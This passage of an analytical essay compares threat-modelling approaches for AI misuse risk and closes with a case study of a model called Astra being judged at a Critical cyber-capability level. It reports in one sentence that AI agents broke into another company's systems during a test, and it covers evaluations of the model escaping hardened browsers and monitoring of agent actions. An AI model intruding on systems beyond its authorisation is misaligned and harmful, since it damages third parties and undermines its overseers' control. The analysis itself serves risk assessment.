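The number of attempts can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a hard question 3% of the time. Testers have a 14% chance of getting at least one usable answer if they ask five times, and a 95% chance if they ask a hundred times. A cell with six months could easily ask a hundred times, and its skilled members might recognise the good answer. The extra attempts would help a novice less, because a novice might not recognise it.

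Zhang also compares a radicalised graduate researcher working alone with a criminal gang of five, both of which might pass for "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology and would mostly need help with planning, so Zhang suggests testing long planning tasks with participants at doctoral level or above. The gang has more money and technical skill but knows little about its targets, so a test for the gang should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target and reduces the expertise needed for an attack.

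The ratings still leave room for disagreement. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is meant for people who run their own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The gang gets an infrastructure rating meant for groups that own their infrastructure, although it rents. Two companies could easily differ by a tier, and that might determine whether participants face the company's filters or work with an unfiltered copy of the model. A low rating for technical skill is especially risky if the company publishes the model's weights, because a more expert stranger could remove the safeguards and share the altered model with the cell.

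### What practitioners do

Studies of security specialists at work give only weak support to the idea that they start from the attacker.

Many threat modelers begin with the system they have to protect. In Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* survey, which had contributions from more than 60 organisations, 88% of respondents said their company's approach included STRIDE. Verreydt and colleagues also found STRIDE to be the most common method, partly because it is easy to explain. Their interviewees mentioned particular attackers less often than threats and weaknesses in general, and one complained that many people never discuss who they are up against.

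Others follow no fixed method. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) asked 12 experts in medical-device security to think aloud while each looked for threats to two of three invented devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. In 11 of the 24 exercises, the expert switched between ways of working through the system, and in six the expert went through its components one by one. Several experts proposed a defence before naming any threat, often because of something they had seen in an earlier job.

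Open-source programmers were even less systematic. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them for *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical* and found that almost all considered threats only as they came to mind. Many kept a mental checklist and went through it when a feature looked risky. Most had little time, since many were volunteers, and they thought methods such as STRIDE and attack trees were too much work.

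The best evidence that structured threat modelling improves security comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied 25 of the command's 67 staff, none of whom had applied a threat-modelling method at work. When asked how they set priorities, seven said they protected the most important services, seven followed compliance rules, six used risk management and three looked at which systems were most open to attack.

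The researchers gave 25 participants an hour's class and an hour of individual practice in a method called Center of Gravity. Thirty days later, 20 of them were using it regularly. Over 120 days, defences the participants devised blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three weaknesses in public web servers. These results are impressive for two hours of training, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much another method would have achieved.

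It also does not show that starting from the attacker works best, because Center of Gravity starts with what the organisation is trying to achieve. Staff find the asset on which everything else depends, work out what could disable it, and only then ask who or what could take advantage. Thinking about the attacker did help some of them set priorities. One said, "If the adversary doesn't care, then it's all just fluff," and began to judge any proposed defence by that test.

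Practitioners don't seem to trust likelihood scores much either. One of the Dutch interviewees said that developers asked to rate a risk "would still be guessing it", even with a method to follow. This is only one person's opinion, and none of these studies was designed to compare the likelihood-and-impact framing with the threat-actor-centred one. Each study covers between 12 and 25 people, and most of the Dutch interviewees already advocated threat modelling.

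The studies also concern ordinary computer security, and none of them observed an AI company deciding whether its model could help someone commit mass murder. The closest evidence is what companies say about themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies mostly use capability thresholds for cyber risk, and limits based on likelihood or severity are hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. This fits the idea that companies avoid likelihood scores. But the Forum also says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Companies consider the attacker later, when they write the scenario.

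### Limits of the framing

The Kill Chain, ATT&CK and the Diamond Model are all based on past intrusions, but developers worry most about attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Zhang addresses this by describing the resources attackers might have, whether or not anyone like them has acted. This only partly solves the problem, because the money and time tiers come from past plots. If a model allowed a group to do for $5,000 what used to cost $500,000, the group's place on the money scale would be correct, but an assessor who relied on past cases would badly underestimate what the group could do. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises companies to keep updating their threat models as attackers try new techniques.

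A profile also contains no estimate of how many people fit it. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a small benefit to many novices against a large benefit to one attacker. If each novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten attempts will almost certainly all fail, but ten thousand would lead to about ten successful attacks. A test designer doesn't need to know how many novices there are, because the test is the same regardless, but a manager comparing two risks will have to get an estimate from somewhere else.

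Zhang leaves out intent, the hardest of the three elements to observe. All six attributes are capacities that would help someone cause harm. This is reasonable for testing, because testers can assume that the attacker intends harm. Capability is also a steadier basis for planning, because intent can change quickly while scientific training takes years. But many harmless graduate students would match the radicalised researcher on every attribute. A company that treated everyone who fits the profile as a threat would greatly overstate the danger, and it could not use the profile to identify the one user who meant harm.

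An assessor who considers only threat actors will miss harms that no attacker causes. Experienced practitioners seem to know this. Eleven of the 12 medical-device experts raised patient safety when they discussed what could go wrong. One pointed out that a surgical robot might lose its power or connection through human error as well as sabotage, and suggested a regular signal that would help guard against both. Where no single defence covers both causes, a company can analyse accidents separately. One expert warned that separate analysis becomes dangerous when the safety and security teams don't understand each other's work. Half of the group wanted to combine the safety and security processes but knew of no suitable method.

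## Can an attacker's choice be given a probability?

An attacker profile leaves out how likely anyone is to attack, and an assessor who wants to calculate expected harm has to get that number from somewhere. American counter-terrorism analysts had the same problem after September 11, 2001, and argued about it for years. Many of them worked from a formula that McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, describe as a common expression for security risk:

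risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. The formula is expected harm with the probability split into two parts.

The objection to giving an attacker's choice a probability is that attackers adapt, so an estimate made before a defence goes up may no longer hold afterwards. This is a serious fault, because analysts wanted the probability in order to choose the defence. Attackers' choices also depend on what they know, which may include things the defenders don't. Some critics argue that experts should not assign probabilities to an attacker's decisions at all, but that claim needs a separate argument.

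### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The dispute was most heated over a computer model that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive had called on DHS to assess biological threats every two years. The department's first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the risk that terrorists would use them.

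The analysts borrowed their method from studies of nuclear reactor safety. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes their event tree, which had 17 stages, starting with how often a group starts an attack and continuing through the choice of target and agent to production, transport and detection. The target stage had eight branches, including large open buildings, the water supply and letters. Experts supplied the probabilities, so the model treated a terrorist's choice of target much as a reactor study treats the failure of a valve. The computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the expected number of deaths.

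DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review this work. In 2008 the council's committee advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had corrected it. The committee reported mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but its more basic objection was that, in a problem this complicated, the probability that an adversary will take a particular course "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should start with what the attackers want, can do and can see, and work out what they would choose.

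Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), illustrated the point in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* by imagining experts applying the method before September 11. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it choosing aeroplanes as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

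This example is less damaging than it sounds, because any attack described in enough detail has a small probability, and an assessor is supposed to add up the probabilities of all possible attacks before deciding whether terrorism as a whole deserves attention. The better criticism is that al-Qaeda picked that target and that weapon because it expected them to work together, so an expert who judged each choice without considering the result would have set both probabilities too low.

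### When threat and vulnerability move together

Cox, the critic of risk matrices, points out in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) that the formula does not adjust for correlation between its terms. This fault would remain even if every number in the formula came from good data.

Suppose a successful attack would do equal harm at two sites. At site 1, there is a 0.5 chance on any day that attackers will strike, and a 0.5 chance that a security gap would let them through. An insider tells the attackers about every gap, so they strike on exactly the days when there is one, and the daily chance of a successful attack is 0.5. At site 2, both chances are 0.6, but the guards usually hear about an attack beforehand and close the gap. The chance that an attack and a gap coincide there is 0.2, the lowest possible when each has a 0.6 chance (0.6 + 0.6 −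 1).

| Site | Threat | Vulnerability | Threat × vulnerability | True chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

A manager who could protect only one site would choose site 2, even though site 1 is two and a half times as likely to be attacked successfully.

The formula gives the right answer if vulnerability means the chance of success on the days when attackers come. That chance is 1 at site 1 and one in three at site 2, so the products are 0.5 and 0.2. But an inspector who tests the gates on random days will measure vulnerabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Cox's example therefore shows how people can put the wrong numbers into the formula, and AI developers can make the same mistake. If a company tests its safeguards in an ordinary week and they hold 95% of the time, an attacker who waits for someone to publish a new way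 around them will succeed much more than 5% of the time.

Brown and Cox (2011) similarly argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an analyst can't estimate vulnerability without knowing how patient the attackers are. If attackers strike only when their chance of success reaches some level, a patient group will set that level high, wait longer and succeed more often.

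### Switching

Correlation can mislead an analyst even if attackers never change their plans, and a further error can arise when they do. Suppose an attacker will make one attempt, using either route A, which succeeds 40% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 30% of the time. A successful attack by either route would do 100 units of harm. The attacker prefers A, so the expected harm is 40 units.

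The defender now spends its budget on halving A's success rate. If the assessor still assumes that the attacker will use A, the calculated risk falls from 40 to 20. But an attacker who notices the change will use B, which leaves the risk at 30. The actual reduction is 10, half of what the assessor calculated, and further spending on A will not reduce the risk any more.

The static score can also lead an assessor to choose the wrong defence. Suppose the same budget could take 15 points off A and 5 off B, leaving both at 25%. An assessor who assumes the attacker will use A would reject this plan because 25% is worse than 20%, but it is the better plan against an attacker who switches, because 25% is lower than 30%.

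McGill and colleagues had already tried to build switching into the formula. They derive the likelihood of each attack from how attractive it looks to the attacker compared with the alternatives, so protecting one target raises the likelihood of attacks on the others. For example, if attackers chose between the two routes in proportion to their chances of success, 57% would use A at first and only 40% would use it after the defender had halved A's success rate. Expected harm would fall from about 36 to 26.

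How readily attackers switch depends on the time, money and effort it takes. A group that has spent three years learning to grow one bacterium may stay with it even if a vaccine makes success less likely. But someone refused by one chatbot can open another within a minute. A developer that blocks a dangerous request reduces the risk from its own product, but the risk to the public is unchanged if the person gets the same help elsewhere.

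### What the attacker finds out

Brown and Cox also consider attackers who learn about the assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacker then uses the third, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker knew about it. An attacker who knows little might instead copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. The ranking would then prove correct even if the experts had drawn it up at random.

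A defender can avoid both problems by keeping the assessment secret, but Brown and Cox's next example applies even then. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so on these figures the attacker should choose B, and the defender should protect heavily against B.

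Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Brown and Cox calculate that protecting only against B would now save 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both would save 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths implied by their figures, including for a case in which the attacker can research both attacks and uses A if both would work.

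| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender can't tell which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, the one whose worst result is least bad. In this example, that is light protection against both.

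Brown and Cox also mistakenly say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because they count attacks instead of harm. They reason that the attacker then gives up if neither attack would work, which lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can find out nothing.

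Their last example is about who the attackers are. A defender has the following invented records of past attacks by two methods.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is four times as dangerous and defend against it. If the new defences pushed everyone towards B, and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

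It is odd that elite attackers who knew all this would have chosen the worse method 99% of the time, unless B required far more resources. The example still shows why an assessor should sort attackers by skill before estimating a likelihood, as the threat-actor-centred framing requires.

### The case for asking experts

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the approach in a 2010 article, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. As Brown and Cox quote them, they saw "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster, because every probability depends on what the assessor knows at the time.

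People can have degrees of belief about other people's choices. A chess player may be 70% sure that her opponent will castle. But she will revise that estimate after moving her queen, and an assessor should likewise revise the probability of an attack after changing the defences.

DHS (2008) had made a more practical defence in its reply to a draft of the council's report. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning, and that one committee member had agreed in a meeting that analysts could do this. DHS also polled outside experts, and it lists John Garrick, co-author of the 1981 definition of risk as a set of triplets, among them. It concluded from the poll and the literature that giving probabilities to terrorists' decisions was a reasonable method, or at worst one that specialists disagreed about.

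A probability that takes account of the attacker's reasoning can still be static. An analyst may know exactly why a group prefers anthrax and estimate a 40% chance that it will use it. If the government then stocks enough vaccine for everyone, the same reasons lead the group to choose a different agent, and the analyst has to estimate again.

Ezell and Collins repeated DHS's argument in a letter about Brown and Cox's article. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have. Ezell and Collins also objected that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is true, but it doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice, and neither side produced evidence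 about that.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that expert probabilities for political and military events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military programme for predicting crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of that programme, which found that a model could come close to the target mostly by predicting that current conditions would continue, but would then miss every new conflict. Forecasts of catastrophic misuse have the same weakness, since a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence of how large the risk is.

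### Attacker-defender games

The committee's alternative was to calculate the attacker's choice. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a model with three steps:

1. The defender invests in defences that are too large to hide.
2. The attacker sees them and chooses whichever affordable attack will do the most expected damage.
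3. The defender limits the damage with whatever it bought in the first step. It can hand out anthrax vaccine, for example, only if it has already stocked some.

The analyst solves the model backwards. For each pair of defence and attack, the analyst works out how much damage would remain after the defender's best response. The analyst then finds the attacker's best option against each defence, and finally chooses the defence for which that option does the least damage. The table applies this method to routes A and B but leaves out the third step. The defender's budget can reduce the attacker's chances of success by 20 percentage points in total.

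| Defence | Harm by route A | Harm by route B | Attacker's choice | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | A | 40 |
| Everything on A | 20 | 30 | B | 30 |
| Everything on B | 40 | 10 | A | 40 |
| 15 points off A, 5 off B | 25 | 25 | Either | 25 |

The analyst finds the best defence without asking an expert how likely the attacker is to use route A.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) builds a model of this kind for bioterrorism and compares it with standard probabilistic analysis. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. The underestimate arises because the average harm across an attacker's options can never exceed the harm from the worst one. If experts think the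 attacker is equally likely to use A or B, the expected harm with no defence is 35, but an attacker who picks the more harmful route does 40.

Parnell and colleagues used made-up data, so they showed that the two methods can disagree, but not how much they disagree about real pathogens. They also kept probabilistic analysis for assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks. The success rates of 40% and 30% in the table are ordinary probabilities, and someone has to estimate them before the game can begin. Ezell and Collins replied in the same journal with *Response to Parnell, Smith, and Moxley* (2010).

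Game theory can also give an attacker's choice a probability. Suppose the defender has a single patrol, which halves the success rate on whichever route it watches, and the attacker can't see where it is. If the patrol always watched A, attackers would learn to use B. The defender does best by watching A on a random five days out of seven. The attacker's best response is to choose A with a probability of three in seven, and about 26% of attempts succeed. This probability depends on both sides' options, so the analyst would recalculate it if the patrol improved. Banks and Anderson, in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, apply game theory to a smallpox attack and use risk analysis to estimate the uncertain costs.

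DHS reasonably objected that the committee's models assume attackers know which choice will do the most damage. Even after years of modelling, the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and a terrorist group would know less. The group's choice depends on the damage it expects to do, and DHS said it had no data on that.

The council accepts that its model is "very conservative". It argues that if the terrorists want something other than maximum deaths, the defender will do better than the model predicts. That is true of any given defence, but the model can still recommend the wrong one. If the attacker in the table never hears about the new defences and goes ahead with route A, the recommended plan leaves a risk of 25, while spending everything on A would have left 20.

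A larger gap is that the game model can't estimate absolute risk, because it predicts what an attacker would do on the assumption that there is one. The committee advised DHS to delete the first stage of its event tree, which estimated how often terrorists start an attack.

### Adversarial risk analysis

An analyst can model what the attacker might believe instead of assuming that the attacker knows everything. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed this method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). A later survey of the field in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* calls it a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge usually made in standard game theory, which is that each side knows the other's aims and options and knows that the other knows its own.

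The analyst, working for the defender, first lists the attacker's options, what each would cost, how likely each seems to the attacker to succeed and how much the attacker wants the result. The defender doesn't know most of these values, so the analyst gives each one a range, with a probability for every part of the range. A computer then picks one value from each range and finds what an attacker with those beliefs and aims would do. After thousands of repetitions, the share of runs in which the attacker chooses a given attack is the probability of that attack. The analyst repeats this for every defence under consideration and recommends the one with the lowest expected harm.

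Suppose the defender is considering spending everything on route A and thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker will find out. In 1,000 runs, about 700 attackers learn of the defence and use B, and about 300 don't and use A. The expected harm is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20, or 27. Dividing the budget between the routes is better, because it leaves a harm of 25 whether or not the attacker finds out. If the chance of discovery were only 40%, spending everything on A would be better, with an expected harm of 24. The attacker's options can also include doing nothing, which lets the analyst estimate how many attackers a defence would deter.

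The method requires experts who could not reliably predict an attack to judge the attacker's aims, beliefs and sources of information. Some of these judgments are easier, because captured documents and past trials may show what a group wanted and what it thought would work. Others are just as hard, and a long simulation can make a guess look like a finding. The analyst also has to decide how many steps of reasoning to follow, since the attacker may be trying to predict the defender, who is trying to predict the attacker. In practice, analysts stop after a step or two.

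### One likelihood for each defence

The objection defeats only static likelihoods, as the critics themselves mostly accept. The National Research Council's report says that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed. The committee objected to relying exclusively on experts' guesses about terrorists' decisions. Brown and Cox say that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. In their own example, they use only what the defender knows to give attack A a probability of 40% and attack B 60%.

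The same example can be used to test their preference for robust decisions. Suppose the attacker can either find out nothing or find out whether B will work. Heavy protection against B is better if the attacker can find out nothing, and light protection against both is better if the attacker can find out whether B will work. The two options have equal expected deaths when the chance that the attacker can find out is 62.5%. A defender who is confident that the chance is 10% should protect heavily against B. Preparing for the worst case by protecting lightly against both would cause about 50,000 more deaths on average. A defender who has no idea whether the chance is 10% or 90% has a good reason to prefer the robust choice.

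An assessor who uses likelihoods should estimate a separate one for each decision the developer might make. A developer choosing between releasing a model with filters, releasing it without them and waiting six months needs three estimates, each based on what attackers would do in that situation. The estimate for the filtered release should allow for attackers who rephrase their requests, switch to another company's model or give up. The developer should revise this estimate once attackers have had time to look for ways around the filters.

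A fixed likelihood is good enough in some cases. If thousands of people a month try the same simple fraud, last month's count is a fair guide to next month's, and a company will soon notice if they change their methods. A fixed likelihood may also be good enough if attackers can't see a defence or would find it very hard to switch methods. Developers can rarely rely on past counts for catastrophic misuse, because there are hardly any attacks to count. Some models of AI misuse nevertheless hold attackers' behaviour fixed while the safeguards change.

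None of these methods provides good evidence of how many people would attempt a catastrophe. An attacker-defender game assumes an attacker exists. Adversarial risk analysis can estimate what share of potential attackers a defence would deter, but only if someone supplies their number.

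## Assuming an attacker instead of estimating one

Nuclear regulators also lack a good estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, because attacks on power stations are rare. They have written security rules that don't require one. The regulator sets a fixed description of an attacker, called the design basis threat, and each plant's owner must show that its guards, barriers and alarms would defeat that attacker. An owner can't pass by pointing out that nobody has ever attacked the plant, because the test doesn't consider the likelihood of an attack.

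### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat. Its public rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, can arrive by land or water, and may have help from an employee. The rule also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the number of attackers and their exact equipment secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach vital equipment at each plant, and inspectors judge whether the guards stop it.

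The description has an upper limit. Owners do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because defending against one is the government's job. In 2007 the commission also left a deliberate airliner crash out of the design basis threat, relying largely on aviation security and the armed forces to prevent one.

For accidents, the commission does use probabilities. Its rules include a fixed list of accidents that every reactor must survive, such as the break of a large cooling pipe, but it also expects estimates of how often accidents will happen. A common benchmark is severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Under safety goals from 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident.

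The commission left sabotage out of those goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It gave a similar reason in 2002, when it refused to study terrorism in the environmental review of a proposed storage site for spent fuel. It argued that nobody could determine the risk of an attack, so the analysis would probably be meaningless, and that sensitive security matters shouldn't be discussed in a public review. It also considered an attack too far removed from its decision to license the site. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in a 2006 case about a plant in California. The judges held that an agency can study an unlikely disaster without an exact probability, and that the commission's security work showed it took the danger seriously. Another appeals court sided with the commission in 2009.

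### Harm given an attempt

An analyst who assumes an attack can still calculate how bad it would be. Conditional risk is the harm to expect if someone makes an attempt:

conditional risk = chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Conditional risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence when threat is set to 1. Multiplying conditional risk by the number of attempts per year gives expected harm per year. The table compares the two measures for three invented cases. Each terrorist cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in any year.

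| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Conditional risk (deaths per attempt) | Expected harm (deaths per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen attack, ten cells | 0.001 | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Pathogen attack, ten thousand cells | 1 | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Criminal attacks on hospital networks | 50 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 25 |

A pathogen attack has 4,000 times the conditional risk of an attack on a hospital network, regardless of how many cells there are. But the hospital attacks have a higher expected harm than the pathogen if there are ten cells, and a far lower one if there are ten thousand.

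A design basis threat is more demanding than a calculation of conditional risk, because the regulator also sets the attacker's strength and expects the defence to win. An owner who showed that the attackers would succeed only 2% of the time would know the plant's conditional risk, but would still have to correct whatever weakness let them through.

### Plausible threats and named attackers

An AI developer that wants to assume an attacker must first decide which attacks to consider. Developers commonly use a plausibility test, keeping a threat if someone can describe a believable route from the model to the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a danger to meet several conditions before it qualifies for close tracking. One is that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. Another is that the same actor could not have done the same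 thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria.

Neither condition depends on how often anyone would try the attack. An attack that someone might attempt once in a million years can meet both conditions as easily as one that criminals attempt every week.

American officials have used a stricter test for terrorism. *Threat-Based Approach to Risk* (French, Kim and Vasilev, 2008) describes a national assessment of the danger to infrastructure such as dams and banks. The assessment included only attack methods that terrorists had shown they could use, or that intelligence reports indicated they were trying to acquire. This test would exclude much of what AI developers worry about. OpenAI, for example, expressly allows for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

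Once a company has chosen its threats, it can specify how strong an attacker to assume. Companies often do this when they set security goals for model weights, and they can use RAND's tiers of attacker as a scale. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said the new measures should withstand criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others. It excluded the most sophisticated attackers, such as state programmes that single out the company. A reactor owner can rely on the government to defend against foreign armies, but it is less clear who would protect an AI company from the attackers it excludes.

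Tests for misuse also make assumptions about the attacker. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using its most capable settings and the best supporting software available, to approximate the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

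### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Test results are often ambiguous. A developer can then either wait for proof that the model has crossed a capability threshold or add safeguards once it can no longer show that the model is below it. "Cannot rule out" judgements take the second approach, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons assistance, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stronger protections.

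The argument for acting early depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a delay to build safeguards would cost $200 million, and releasing the model without them would cause $10 billion of damage on average if it has the dangerous capability. The delay is then worth its cost whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%, so a company that waited until it was 90% sure would be waiting far too long.

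This calculation still depends partly on the number of attackers, because the $10 billion is an expected harm. If attackers were ten times rarer, the average damage would be $1 billion, and the delay would be worthwhile only if the probability that the model has the capability were above 20%, rather than 2%. A company can say that it "cannot rule out" a capability at either probability, so readers can't tell from the phrase how much doubt was enough to justify the delay.

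The rule also needs a way to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Because tests give only a lower bound on capability, an assessor who demanded certainty could never clear a capable model. OpenAI partly addresses this by setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model scores below them, the company's internal safety committee may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold.

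### The Astra decision

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, bases this judgement on experts' assessments and on internal tests from the preceding few days, which had shown large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

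A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Both criteria describe what the model can do, so OpenAI didn't have to know whether anyone intended to use it that way.

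OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's network access, strengthening protection of the model's weights, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and said it would have government agencies and outside organisations test the model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Pausing only some of the work complied with that rule only if the new controls met that standard or the rule did not yet apply to a model whose level was uncertain.

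People can easily mistake "cannot rule out" for a positive finding. Three days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra "after it reached critical hacking abilities", although OpenAI had not yet said that Astra had reached them.

On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened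 operating system from an ordinary user's account.

An outside test gave a more mixed result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in widely used products, but it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition also requires hardened targets, so whether Astra met it depended partly on how much protection a target needs to count as hardened.

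OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities.

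A separate incident also affected the timetable. During a test, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI does not attribute this pause to the Critical judgement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) places the judgement soon after the incident and describes further tightening of controls.

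The most direct independent evidence came in December. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the totals at 11 out of 11 runs for Astra and 12 out of 12 for its successor. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with its successor. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were at the Critical level.

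These results measure conditional risk. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and assumed that someone would direct them at the network. The assumed attack was also easier than many real ones would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But at $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts, which suggests that cost would deter few attackers who obtained an unprotected copy.

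Later evidence supported OpenAI's early judgement, and waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks of development. But we can't tell from one confirmed suspicion how often such judgements are false alarms.

### Why fix the attacker?

Assuming an attacker let OpenAI act within a day of reaching its judgement. If it had first needed to estimate how many people would attempt a catastrophic cyberattack with Astra, it would probably still have been debating the number when the model was ready. OpenAI's announcements about Astra include test scores and refusal rates but no such estimate.

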